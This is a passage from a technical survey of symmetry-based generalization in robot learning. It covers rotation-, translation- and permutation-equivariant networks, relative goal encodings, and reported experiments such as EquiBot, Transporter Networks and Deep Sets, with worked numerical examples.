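The contrastive training may be another cause. It compares states the agent reached with random states from other trips. When all the goals are in one quadrant, those random states cluster there too, so the critic gets less training in distinguishing goals in opposite directions. Rotating the data doesn't fix this, because it rotates both states in a pair together and leaves the angle between them unchanged. With so few runs, the result may also be partly due to chance.

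Success rates for each quadrant would help to separate these explanations. Asymmetric physics should lower them outside the training quadrant, whereas a poorly trained critic should lower them everywhere.

The benefit also depends on how much the goals vary. In a task where a robot moves an object into a bin, a plain agent that used the distance between the two vectors performed best in the comparison. Tangri and colleagues attribute this to the small variation in goal positions, which limits how much a rotation symmetry can help.

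### The gaps between eight rotations

Suppose a robot starts at the centre of a table and its training goals fill a wedge 30 degrees wide. Eight evenly spaced rotations of the wedge cover 240 of the 360 degrees and leave eight gaps of 15 degrees. To leave no gaps, the wedge must be at least 45 degrees wide for eight rotations, or 90 degrees for four. One quadrant is exactly 90 degrees wide, so quarter turns are enough for Tangri and colleagues' test.

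Suppose the point agent is equivariant to all translations and eight rotations, is trained in the unit square, and is then given a goal 1.3 away in a direction 20 degrees above the horizontal. The displacement is about (1.22, 0.44), which is too wide for the square. Turning it by 45 degrees gives about (0.55, 1.18), which is too tall, and the other six rotations fail too. At this distance, the square only contains trips within about 5 degrees of a diagonal. Sixteen rotations would include a turn of 22.5 degrees, which gives about (0.96, 0.88) and fits. But the training density of this displacement is only about 0.005, compared with 1 for the shortest trips, so the agent would have had very little practice at it.

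Inside a gap, the agent depends on ordinary interpolation between neighbouring orbits. Such interpolation probably explains Wang and colleagues' success at random orientations, but the proof of equivariance does not show how accurate the interpolation is.

Using more rotations narrows the gaps between them, but every feature in the network then needs one number per rotation. Wang and colleagues found that 8 rotations generally beat 4, and 4 beat 2. Tangri and colleagues found that 4, 8 and 16 rotations did about equally well. These comparisons mostly concern learning on the usual training tasks and don't measure how well an agent handles goals in a gap. Tangri and colleagues also tried the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, but only on a simple reaching task, partly because training took much longer.

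### Continuous rotations, translation and scale

Making every feature a 2D vector avoids the gaps. A layer can then form weighted sums of vectors, such as 2u − 3v. Rotating u and v by any angle rotates 2u − 3v by the same angle, so the layer is equivariant to all rotations. An ordinary ReLU would break this equivariance because it sets negative horizontal and vertical coordinates to zero separately, which makes its output depend on the choice of axes. The nonlinearity instead uses quantities that no rotation changes, such as the inner product of two vectors. These networks are called vector neurons.

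*EquiBot* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses vector neurons to imitate human demonstrations. Its input is a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces of the relevant objects. The vector neurons handle rotation because their features are arrows that rotate with the input. To handle translation and scale, the network estimates the centre and size of the point cloud, subtracts the centre from all positions and divides by the size. It then computes an action for this standardized scene and multiplies the resulting movement by the size, so a cloth twice as large leads to movements twice as large.

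The policy produces actions by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The starting noise has no preferred direction and each step is equivariant, so rotating the scene rotates the probability distribution of actions. Two runs may still differ because their noise differs. This randomness lets the agent choose between equally good routes, such as the two ways around a rock.

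In four simulated tasks, Yang, Cao and colleagues rotated the objects about the vertical axis, enlarged the scene up to twofold, moved the objects far from their usual positions, and then combined all three changes. An ordinary diffusion policy performed very well on the original scenes but much worse on the changed ones. A version trained on randomly rotated, scaled and shifted data handled new rotations well but failed when the objects were far away. The equivariant policy's performance dropped the least. Some of the enlarged scenes also changed in proportion by up to a third. The policy's built-in symmetry doesn't cover that change, so those results also reflect some ordinary robustness.

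They also tested the policies on real mobile robots, with 15 demonstration videos (about five minutes) per task and ten attempts per condition. When a robot had to pack new items of clothing into a suitcase, in a scene that had been moved and rotated, the equivariant policy succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts and the ordinary one in none. When it had to fold a new towel in a moved and rotated scene, the equivariant policy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the ordinary one in none. These tests changed the objects as well as their positions, so they can't separate the effect of symmetry from the ability to handle new shapes. The equivariant policy also did better without any change of scene, succeeding in 8 of 10 attempts on a laundry door in its training position, compared with 3 for the ordinary policy.

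All of these transformations apply to the whole scene at once, so if two objects move relative to each other, no single rotation, translation or scaling connects the new scene to the old one. Yang, Cao and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with shape changes other than scaling. Scale symmetry also fails for any robot that can't make the larger movements, such as the point agent.

*EquAct* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses one network for many tasks and handles objects tilted at any angle in three dimensions. Given a written instruction, the network predicts the gripper's next key position and orientation, and a motion planner finds a path there. The instruction has no coordinates, so it stays fixed when the scene and the gripper's target pose rotate. This seems right for "open the drawer" but not for "push the block to the left", whose meaning depends on where the speaker stands.

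Single numbers and arrows are the two simplest kinds of feature in this network. Other kinds, with 5, 7 or more numbers, describe finer variation with direction, much as higher frequencies describe finer detail in a sound. For each kind, a known matrix describes how the numbers change under a rotation by any angle, so the features aren't limited to a fixed set of rotations. For the gripper's orientation, however, the network is trained to score a fixed grid of 36,864 options. Most rotations don't map this grid onto itself, so a choice restricted to the grid can be off by up to about half its spacing.

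Zhu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four physical tasks and on 18 simulated tasks with 249 instructions. In simulation, they report this improvement both for objects turned on the table and for objects tilted in space. They also trained on data randomly rotated by up to 45 degrees about the vertical axis and 5 degrees about the horizontal ones, so their comparison with other methods does not isolate the architecture's contribution.

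### Prediction error in a rotated world

Rotation equivariance can also be built into a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action so that a planner can try out actions before the agent takes them. Hongbo Wang's single-author preprint of June 2026 studies such models. Its experiments are small enough to run on a laptop, and it includes no systematic tests of how often an agent completes its task, but its main theoretical result is simple enough to check by hand.

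The model encodes an observation and predicts the code of the next one. If the encoder and predictor are equivariant, rotating the scene rotates both the predicted code and the true one. The difference between them rotates too, without changing length. The prediction error is therefore exactly the same at every orientation, provided that the world has the same symmetry. This is true for any weights, including untrained ones, so equivariance alone doesn't make the error small. In one three-dimensional test the error was about 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

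The experiments confirm that the equivariant models' error stays constant, but as Hongbo Wang points out, this only checks the code, since the theorem guarantees the result. The results for ordinary networks trained on the same limited range of orientations, without rotated data, are more informative. Over five runs, their error at the worst unseen orientations was typically 12.7 times their error at familiar ones in a simulated pushing task, and 17.2 times in a task with three-dimensional point clouds. On recordings from a real robot arm, both kinds of model predicted about equally well at the original orientations. Rotating the recorded data in random directions made the ordinary model's error about 11 times as large.

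Equivariance can also make a network worse at the orientations it trained on. In a simulation where objects twist each other as they interact, the ordinary model's error at familiar orientations was 0.07, while the equivariant model's was 0.30. The equivariant model's layers could not represent the twisting force, which multiplies directions together. At unseen orientations, the ordinary model's error rose about twelvefold, to well above 0.30.

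A model whose prediction error is the same at every orientation leads to equally good behaviour at every orientation only if the planner is also rotationally symmetric. Hongbo Wang tested this on 48 tasks in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target angle, running each task at the familiar orientation and again in rotated form. The planner searched through random action sequences and restricted actions to a disc, so the limit on their size was the same in every direction. With the equivariant model, the final error in the block's angle differed by no more than 0.0001 degrees between the two versions. With the ordinary model, it was 3.7 degrees larger on average in the rotated version (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.0).

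The preprint then repeated the experiment with a planner that limited each action component separately, so the permitted actions formed a square, and also adjusted its random search separately along each axis. The equivariant model still showed no clear average difference between the two versions, but the error on individual tasks now changed by up to 34 degrees.

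## Relative goal coordinates and translation-equivariant networks

Translation symmetry can be easier to build in than rotation symmetry, which took special layers. If the agent receives coordinates, the engineer can subtract the agent's position from the goal's and give the network only the difference. The point agent's network then has two inputs instead of four. If the agent receives an image, there are no coordinates to subtract, so engineers rely on convolutional layers, which treat all parts of an image in nearly the same way.

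### Subtracting the agent's position

A relative goal encoding describes the goal from the agent's own position, and the simplest one is the difference g − s. A policy that uses only this difference has the form π(s, g) = f(g − s). If the start and the goal both move by the same vector c, the policy chooses the same action, because (g + c) − (s + c) = g − s. This is correct on the open plane, where actions are displacements.

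Conversely, every translation-invariant policy has the form f(g − s). If π(s + c, g + c) = π(s, g) for all s, g and c, then setting c = −s gives π(s, g) = π(0, g − s). Using g − s as the policy's input therefore excludes only policies that violate the symmetry. By the same substitution, a translation-invariant critic has the form Q(s, a, g) = Q(0, a, g − s).

The encoding is harmful if the task lacks the symmetry. For example, g − s contains no information about how close the agent is to a wall.

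Giving the network g − s in addition to s and g doesn't guarantee the symmetry, because training may not lead it to ignore the absolute coordinates. If a robot's command is a destination, such as "move the gripper to (0.3, 0.7)", the command should shift with the scene. The engineer then has to add the agent's position to the network's output, so that the command is s + f(g − s).

### The agent's own frame

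A wheeled robot has a heading as well as a position. Write x for its position and θ for its heading, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis, and R(φ) for the rotation through the angle φ. The goal's position in the robot's own frame is

d = R(−θ)(g − x).

The first coordinate of d is the distance ahead, and the second is the distance to the left. A robot at (2, 1) that faces north, with its goal at (2, 4), has the difference (0, 3). Rotating this 90 degrees clockwise gives d = (3, 0), so the goal is 3 ahead. A robot at (5, 5) that faces west, with its goal at (2, 5), also has d = (3, 0). A network that receives only d treats the two situations as the same.

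Rotating the whole scene through φ and then translating it by c changes x to R(φ)x + c, g to R(φ)g + c and θ to θ + φ. The new input is R(−θ − φ)R(φ)(g − x) = R(−θ)(g − x), so d stays the same. Conversely, a rotation followed by a translation can always move the robot to the origin with heading zero, and this moves the goal to d. Any policy that is invariant under all rotations and translations of the scene can therefore depend only on d.

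The actions must also use the robot's frame, such as "0.1 forward". If the motors expect compass directions, the program has to rotate the network's output through θ first. This method covers every angle, without the gaps left by a network with eight built-in rotations. But it needs an accurate heading. A heading error of 5 degrees shifts a goal 3 metres away by about 26 centimetres.

The point agent has no heading, but an engineer could orient the frame by the direction of the goal instead. The goal is then always straight ahead, and the only remaining input is the distance |g − s|. This matches the earlier result that two trips share an orbit under rotations and translations exactly when they have the same length. But the frame is undefined at the goal, and a tiny movement near the goal can turn the frame by a large angle.

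Some of the robots described earlier used a relative frame for translation and equivariant layers for rotation. Wang and colleagues centred the frame on the gripper, whereas EquiBot defines its frame relative to the scene, not the robot.

### Which trips the difference covers

As shown earlier, training in the unit square covers differences with both coordinates between −1 and 1. If the agent is at (4.2, 4.9) and its goal is at (4.8, 4.1), all four absolute coordinates are far outside their training range. The difference is (0.6, −0.8), which is within range, so an agent that has learned f well in the square will also do well here.

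Case (c), the trip from (0, 0) to (3, 0), starts with the difference (3, 0). The difference stays outside the training range until the agent is within 1 of the goal. At 0.1 per step, this takes at least 20 steps, during which the agent depends on extrapolation.

For this task, extrapolation is easier than it was with absolute coordinates. The differences in the training data surround the origin, and the best step is the same for every goal in a given direction that is more than 0.1 away, so f is constant along almost all of each ray from the origin. A network may get this right if its output levels off far from the training data, or if it continues in a straight line and its slope at the edge of the data is close to zero. Extrapolation is harder for the critic, because the value keeps falling with distance. Some other methods instead compare far goals with a training example.

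### Fixed and agent-centred views in games

In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues tested relative views on simple arcade games, where the agent normally sees the whole map from a fixed viewpoint. They changed the image in three ways. Centring moves the avatar, the figure the agent controls, to the middle and fills the empty space with black. Rotating turns the image so that the avatar faces up. Cropping keeps only the area around the avatar, so it always includes centring. When the image is rotated, the program also has to rotate the agent's chosen action back before passing it to the game.

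The cleanest test is a game called Simple Zelda, in which the avatar must fetch a key and then reach a door on a map without inner walls. The avatar starts in the middle, with the key and door on its left in all 1,190 training levels and on its right in all 1,190 test levels. The full Zelda game adds walls and enemies, and agents trained on 5 levels and were tested on 45 new ones. In Solarfox, a constantly moving ship collects gems while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map, with 5 training levels and 50 test levels. The table gives the percentage of test levels won, averaged over three trained agents.

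| View in Ye and colleagues | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 22.0 | 86.4 |

In Simple Zelda, every version won nearly all the training levels, but centring alone hardly helped on the test levels. The orbit argument explains why. Because the avatar starts in the middle, the key starts to its left in every training level and to its right in every test level. A half-turn can move the key from the avatar's left to its right, but a translation can't, because it leaves their relative position unchanged.

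Exact rotation symmetry should have given an even better result than 70.5%. If the map is symmetric about its centre, each test level is a training level rotated by 180 degrees. The avatar started each game facing a random direction, so an agent with the rotated view should win about as often as in training.

In early experiments, the agents failed in this way partly because they used the pixels of the rotated avatar to infer which way the original map was facing, and had memorized that they should go left. Ye and colleagues therefore replaced the avatar with a plain square, which improved the test results in every experiment. They found no further gain from replacing all the other objects with squares, and they don't explain the remaining shortfall.

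Solarfox shows the opposite pattern. Centring raised the win rate from 49% to 86%, which makes sense because the distances to gems, bullets and edges matter most in this game. Rotating without centring reduced the win rate to 1.5% and also harmed training, possibly because the avatar's position in the image then jumps whenever it turns.

Cropping helped most in the full Zelda game, but it isn't a symmetry. It assumes that distant objects don't affect the best action, and Ye and colleagues warn that this assumption would fail in a game where the agent must deal with a faraway enemy before the enemy grows stronger. Even with all three changes, the agent lost most of the new Zelda levels. In a fourth game, Boulderdash, no version of the agent won more than 1% of the test levels.

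### Several frames at once

Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *Building Portable Options*, had applied a similar idea to transfer whole skills between tasks with different state spaces. Their agent learns each skill in "agent-space", a set of features that exist in every task and always mean the same thing, such as a robot's distance readings, rather than in "problem-space", the full state of one particular task. A robot that learns to pass through a doorway from its distance readings can use the skill at any similar doorway, whereas a skill learned from room coordinates works only at the original one.

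Agent-space leaves out information that the whole task may require. For example, two doorways can produce identical readings although only one leads to the goal. A robot can solve this problem by choosing skills in problem-space and carrying them out in agent-space.

It can also help to describe a movement in more than one relative frame. In *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval*, Calinon reviews models that adapt recorded movements to new situations, focusing on those that use frames of reference, which can be attached to objects. Suppose a person shows a robot how to take a cup from a shelf and put it on a tray, with the shelf and the tray in different places each time. Measured from the shelf, the demonstrations are nearly identical at the start and vary a lot at the end, while the reverse is true when they are measured from the tray.

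For a new scene, a common method predicts the gripper's position in each coordinate frame and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the frame in which the demonstrations varied less. Suppose the method predicts a horizontal position of 2.0 with variance 0.04 from the shelf frame, and 3.0 with variance 0.01 from the tray frame. Weighting each prediction by one over its variance gives (25 × 2.0 + 100 × 3.0) / 125 = 2.8.

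This can work even if the displacement from shelf to tray never occurred in training, whereas a policy based on g − s alone would have to extrapolate. The start of the movement is familiar in the shelf's frame, and the end is familiar in the tray's frame. Only the middle, where the method blends the two, is new. If the middle matters, for instance because the robot must avoid an obstacle there, the blend may be wrong.

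### A map of action values

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and uses the same weights at every position. For example, suppose a one-dimensional image has five cells with a mark in the second, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the filter adds twice the left neighbour to each cell. The output is (0, 1, 2, 0, 0). If the mark moves two cells to the right, the input becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the output becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 2), which is the same pattern shifted by the same amount.

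If each output is the value of picking something up at that cell, the robot picks at the cell with the highest value, which in both cases is one cell to the right of the mark. A fully convolutional network consists only of layers like this and produces one value per pixel. The action here is a location, so it should move with the scene, and the policy is equivariant under translation rather than invariant.

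*Transporter Networks* (Zeng, Florence and colleagues, 2020) uses such maps to pick up and place objects. One network rates every pixel as a place to pick. Two others turn the image into feature maps, with a list of learned numbers for each pixel. The program cuts out the part of one feature map around the chosen pick and slides it across the other. At each position, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. It also tries the cut-out at 36 orientations, 10 degrees apart. The robot places the object at the position with the highest total.

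For a translation-equivariant network to generalize to new positions, an object must look the same wherever it lies. In ordinary camera images, perspective changes an object's apparent size and shape, so Zeng and colleagues combined depth images into a view from straight above, in which every pixel covers a square of table 3.125 millimetres wide.

Because the cut-out slides across the scene, the total for each candidate placement depends mainly on how the object looks near the pick and how the scene looks near the placement, and much less on the distance between them. If a block and the fixture it fits into move by different amounts, the best placement therefore still follows the fixture. Symmetry under translation of the whole scene would not cover this case, because the displacement between the two changes. Long distances cause no special difficulty, because a ready-made motion routine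 carries the block to its destination.

In simulation, the robot inserted a block into a fixture in 100% of tests after a single demonstration. A dense network, in which every input connects to every unit of the next layer, received the objects' exact positions and succeeded in 4% of tests after one demonstration and 96% after a hundred. A network with convolutional layers followed by dense ones reached only 8% after a thousand demonstrations. All the methods trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scene, so the others could have learned the symmetry of the whole scene from data.

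Translation-equivariant layers alone do not explain the result. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version with separate convolutional maps for picking and placing, without the cut-out. It reached 100% on an easier task, putting red blocks into green bowls, but never exceeded 8% on block insertion. In the demonstrations, the robot gripped the block at various points. The correct placement depends on the grip, but the separate placing map is computed without that information.

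A simplified version of the task tested extrapolation by always starting the block in the same place and varying only the fixture's position. Trained on a single demonstration, the Transporter Network succeeded in all tests, although practically every test position was outside the training range. The network with dense layers after its convolutions succeeded mostly near where the training fixtures were concentrated. The dense networks that received exact positions also failed on some fixtures outside the region their training examples spanned. These networks differed from the Transporter Network in other ways, such as predicting continuous coordinates instead of rating pixels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the symmetry.

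*Learning to Rearrange Deformable Cables, Fabrics, and Bags with Goal-Conditioned Transporter Networks* (2020) extends the design to take a goal as input. The original design generalizes over the orientation of the object it picks but has no matching symmetry for the place location. *Equivariant Transporter Network* (2022) adds rotation-equivariant layers for both picking and placing, so the robot needs fewer demonstrations.

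### Planning on a map

Convolution can also compute the values of whole routes. On a grid map where each step costs 1, the value of the goal is 0, and the value of any other free cell is the highest value among its free neighbours minus 1. Value iteration starts from a rough guess and repeatedly applies this rule to every cell. Because the rule is the same everywhere, it can be implemented as a convolution followed by a maximum. Value iteration networks have this structure but learn the weights from examples. If the map and goal shift together, the values shift with them.

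A planner of this kind needs many repetitions for distant goals because information about the goal travels only one cell per repetition.

*E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with a graph whose nodes can lie anywhere on the plane. (E(2) is the group of all translations, rotations and reflections of the plane.) Each node updates its value using messages from its neighbours. In the translation-equivariant version, a message depends on the two nodes' features and their relative position xᵢ − xⱼ, not on their absolute positions. Equivariant layers handle eight rotations and the matching reflections.

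The planner comes in versions with and without each symmetry, so the experiments compare absolute and relative positions fairly directly. On mazes of 15 by 15 cells, the success rate was 87.1% with absolute positions, 90.8% with relative positions, and 91.5% with relative positions plus rotations and reflections. On mazes of 27 by 27 cells, the rates were 56.0%, 72.5% and 84.5%. However, the gain from relative positions alone is uncertain on the larger mazes, because the standard deviation was 40 points with absolute positions and 32 with relative ones. With all the symmetries, the standard deviation fell to 6 points. Rotations and reflections without relative positions gave a success rate of only 38.5%, lower than with no symmetry.

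Zhao and colleagues also trained planners on graphs of 225 nodes and tested them on larger graphs without further training. The version with all the symmetries did much better than the others. This is plausible because a larger map doesn't need longer edges. If its nodes are as close together as in training, the relative positions used to compute messages are similar to those seen in training, even when the goal is far away. The planner needs observations from every node in advance and a fairly accurate estimate of the robot's location, which real robots often lack.

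### Learning coordinates from camera images

Sometimes an engineer has neither coordinates nor a view from above. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, trained an encoder E that maps a camera image to a point in space in such a way that actions become translations. A recorded step consists of an image s, a gripper movement a and the next image s′. Training minimizes the sum over all steps of

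|E(s′) − E(s) − a|².

If this error is zero, E(s′) = E(s) + a for every step. Summed over a path, the steps give the total movement, which equals the difference between the encodings of the path's two ends. The encoder has therefore recovered the gripper's position, apart from a constant that depends on the choice of origin. For a goal given as an image g, the constant cancels out, and E(g) − E(s) would be the movement that takes the gripper to the goal.

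Reichlin and colleagues instead used the encoder to bring a robot back after it had left the region of its demonstrations. They estimated how densely the demonstrations covered each point in the encoded space. A step in this space is also a gripper movement, so the direction in which the density rises fastest gives an action that leads back towards familiar states. The robot blends this recovery action with the action of an ordinary imitation policy, giving the recovery action more weight where the density is low. On a real robot arm, the combined policy completed tasks that the imitation policy alone failed, including after a push had moved the arm away.

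This encoder is an ordinary network that learned equivariance from data rather than having it built in, so it may be wrong about images from parts of the workspace where the robot never moved. Reichlin and colleagues recommend data that cover the space as evenly as possible, and the rest of the scene has to stay the same. But the data don't need to include successful demonstrations. In their experiments, six recordings of the arm moving around, 1,741 steps in total, were enough.

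### How absolute position leaks into convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are only approximately translation-equivariant in practice, partly because images have borders. If the mark in the row of five cells moves to the last cell, the output is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), because the 2 would belong in a sixth cell that doesn't exist. The highest value falls from 2 to 1, so a later layer can detect that the mark is at the edge.

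In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed that convolutional networks can use the image border to detect location. They placed the same image patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black background and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had one convolutional layer and then took the maximum over all positions, which should have removed any information about location, yet it classified the images perfectly. In deeper networks, the border's influence reaches further inwards, and a common 18-layer network could still tell the cases apart with a 128-pixel black margin around the picture.

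Another of their experiments resembles a test with out-of-range goals. The network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, both blocks were near the top of the image when red was on the left, and near the bottom when red was on the right. A network that padded the image with zeros, the usual method, scored 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement. It scored 8.4% when top and bottom were swapped, so it had mostly learned the blocks' height instead of their left-right order. A robot that trains with all its goals on one side of a table could make a similar mistake.

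One remedy is to let the output extend beyond the image, so that the row of five cells produces a sixth output and the 2 is kept. With this change, the network scored 89.7% on both arrangements. Training a 50-layer network this way took about 15% longer. Kayhan and van Gemert add that a network should use absolute position when it is informative, as it would be for a robot near a wall.

Striding causes a different problem. To save computation, many networks keep only every second output of a layer. Keeping the first, third and fifth cells of (0, 1, 2, 0, 0) gives (0, 2, 0). If the mark moves one cell to the right, the full output is (0, 0, 1, 2, 0), and keeping the same cells gives (0, 1, 0), which loses the 2. If the mark moves two cells, the result is (0, 0, 2), a shifted copy of the original result. The layer is therefore equivariant only for shifts by an even number of cells, and each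 further such layer doubles the required shift.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by one pixel changed an image classifier's top answer in up to 30% of cases. They put the combined stride of one popular network at 60 pixels in each direction, so only one in 3,600 possible shifts preserves its output exactly. Training on shifted images helped only for images similar to those in the training set.

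In principle, Transporter Networks are exactly translation-equivariant only for shifts by multiples of 8 pixels (25 millimetres on the table), and only away from the borders, because three of their layers keep every second output. Tasks such as block insertion required placements within 1 centimetre, so the network's success at new positions is probably due partly to the randomly shifted training scenes as well as to the architecture.

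Blurring a layer's output before discarding cells only partly fixes the problem. *Symmetry-Aware Architecture for Enhanced Generalization in Embodied Visual Navigation* combines blurring with rotation-equivariant layers in a network that chooses a robot's next destination on a map. The paper reports that the robot explores more of unfamiliar buildings than one with a conventional network.

Choosing which cells to keep can solve the problem exactly. Adaptive polyphase sampling, the method in *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021), compares the odd-numbered cells with the even-numbered ones and keeps the set with the larger values. For (0, 1, 2, 0, 0) it keeps the odd cells, (0, 2, 0), and for (0, 0, 1, 2, 0) it keeps the even cells, (0, 2), so both outputs contain the 2. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant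 Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces this fixed rule with a trained one and proves that the resulting networks are exactly shift-invariant or shift-equivariant.

Dense layers at the end of a network break the symmetry even if all the earlier layers preserve it, because a dense layer has a separate weight for every location. Ye and colleagues' game-playing network ended in a dense layer, which helps to explain why centring the image made such a difference in Solarfox even though the first three layers were convolutional. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the network that ended in dense layers first converted its feature maps into the coordinates of the most active points. Its dense layers therefore received absolute coordinates, as the point agent's network did before the subtraction.

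## Permutation-equivariant networks for several objects and goals

A program that describes several blocks to a network has to list them in some order, although the order doesn't affect the scene. Three blocks have 6 possible orders, and six blocks have 720. The reorderings, called permutations, form a group. A network with this group built in applies the same rules to every block, so it can handle some combinations of goals that never occurred in training.

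### Reordering blocks together with their goals

*Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) models the state as s = (u, e₁, …, e_N), where u is the robot's state and eᵢ is the state of object i. The goal g = (g₁, …, g_N) contains one subgoal per object. A permutation h reorders the objects and their subgoals in the same way and leaves u unchanged. The robot's action, such as a movement of its gripper, doesn't refer to objects by their position in the order, so ha = a. In this model the task meets the two conditions for a group-invariant MDP, so the proof given earlier yields Q*(hs, a, hg) = Q*(s, a, g). Zhou and colleagues conclude that every optimal policy is invariant, which again holds only if no two actions tie.

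Some networks have an output for each object, and these outputs should be reordered when the objects are. McClellan, Haghani and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*, trained teams of units for battles in the video game StarCraft II. Their network produces a movement for each unit and a score for attacking each enemy. The network is equivariant because listing the enemies in a different order reorders the scores in the same way.

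### Sum pooling and attention

The simplest design, Deep Sets, applies the same small network φ to every object, adds up the results and passes the total to a second network ρ:

π(s, g) = ρ( φ(u, e₁, g₁) + … + φ(u, e_N, g_N) ).

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the policy is exactly invariant whatever its weights. Zaheer and colleagues proved in 2017 that every permutation-invariant function can take this form. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) cautions that it is unclear how well such models fit tasks in practice.

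Suppose three blocks lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 along the edge of a table and have to go to slots at 7, 8 and 9, in that order. Let φ multiply each block's position by its slot's position. The total is 1 × 7 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 9 = 50, and it stays 50 if the block-slot pairs are listed in a different order. If only the first two slots change places, the total becomes 1 × 8 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 9 = 49, so ρ receives a different input when the blocks have different goals. This works because φ combines each block's position with its slot's position nonlinearly. If φ only subtracted the positions, the total would be 18 in both cases, and the network couldn't distinguish the two assignments. A real φ produces many numbers per object, 256 in Zhou and colleagues' policies.

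Self-attention, the central operation of transformer networks, lets the objects' features influence each other before the sum. For each object i it computes a weighted average of features vⱼ from all the objects,

zᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢ_N v_N,

where the weight wᵢⱼ depends on the contents of entries i and j but not on their places in the list. Suppose block 1 gives the three blocks weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If blocks 1 and 2 change places in the list, the weights for block 1 become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the average is the same as before. The outputs zᵢ therefore change places along with the inputs, and adding them up gives an invariant total.

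Transformers for text add a position label to each input because word order matters. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the label as a separate vector for each position in the sequence, added to the item there. These labels would break the permutation symmetry, so Zhou and colleagues leave them out, as does the earlier *Set Transformer* (2018).

### Three blocks and three slots

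The three blocks in the example can fill the three slots in six ways. Suppose training always uses the goal list (7, 8, 9), so that block 1 goes to slot 7, block 2 to slot 8 and block 3 to slot 9. The blocks are identical and start at positions 1, 2 and 3 in a random order. The other five goal lists are then out-of-range goals.

A test starts the blocks at (1, 2, 3) with the goal list (8, 7, 9). Reordering the first two blocks together with their goals gives the start (2, 1, 3) and the goal list (7, 8, 9), which training covered. Both versions describe the same scene, since the block at position 1 still goes to slot 8, so an invariant policy takes the same action in both. The same argument applies to the other four goal lists, so training on one assignment is enough for all six. A plain network that receives the positions as one long list is not guaranteed to act the same way when the blocks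 are reordered.

The random starts matter because swapping two blocks' goals has the same effect as swapping their starting places, so the symmetry helps only if training included the swapped starts. If the blocks always started at (1, 2, 3), training would only have sent the block at position 1 to slot 7. Sending it to slot 8 would still be new under any joint reordering of the blocks and their goals.

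The requirement disappears if any block may fill any slot. All six goal lists then describe the same task, so the program can reorder the slots without reordering the blocks, and a network can pool the blocks and the slots separately. One of McClellan and colleagues' training tasks is of this kind. Three agents have to cover three targets, and the reward depends on the distance from each target to the nearest agent.

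### Blocks that differ in weight or colour

Suppose block 1 is much heavier than the others, but the list contains only positions. If we swap the entries for blocks 1 and 2, the list describes a different scene, in which the heavy block is where block 2 was. The same push has a different effect in that scene, so reordering is no longer a symmetry. A plain network could learn that the first entry is always the heavy block. An invariant network can't use the order of the entries, so it has to choose the same action for both scenes. If it learns by imitation with squared error, it will choose an average of the two correct actions.

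Colour matters when it links blocks to goals. In Zhou and colleagues' policies, each block comes with its own subgoal, so the network doesn't need colour. In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) instead control a simulated robot arm using images of the current scene and of the goal. An encoder turns each image into an unordered set of features, and the policy has to match the cubes to their goals by appearance. In one experiment they used a different encoder that often merged two cubes into a single entry, and the arm learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals.

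Including the weight or colour in each entry fixes this. That information then moves with its block when the list is reordered, so the symmetry is exact again, but it covers fewer cases. Suppose the three blocks are red, green and blue, and training always sends red to slot 7, green to slot 8 and blue to slot 9. A test that sends red to slot 8 is a new combination, and no reordering turns it into a trained one. The six possible assignments of blocks to slots now belong to six different orbits, and training covered only one. If two blocks are identical and the third differs, there are three orbits with two assignments each.

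The loss depends on how specific the labels are. In one version of their agent, Haramati and colleagues give each cube and its goal a matching number, which makes every cube unique. Zhou and colleagues add only one bit to distinguish cubes from switches, so the cubes remain interchangeable. The robot policy in *GraphPoint* (2026) labels objects by their role, with separate nodes for the gripper, the object it is moving and the reference object. A measured property such as weight has a further advantage over an identifying number, because the network can interpolate between 200 and 300 grams.

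Haramati and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar cubes suggest that missing information about colour does more harm than missing information about weight. With three cubes, their image-based agent succeeded in 91.9% of attempts under training conditions, 37.9% with colours new to the policy, and 55.0% with colours new to both the policy and the image encoder. The encoder maps an unfamiliar colour to the nearest familiar one, such as brown to green. The researchers suspect that this sometimes gives two cubes the same colour, which makes the goal ambiguous.

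Making the cubes ten times heavier or lighter left the success rate at about 88%, although the agent received no information about mass. Haramati and colleagues think this is because the policy reacts at every step to where the cube is. An agent that had to slide a block to its target with a single push would have no chance to correct itself.

### Positions outside the training region

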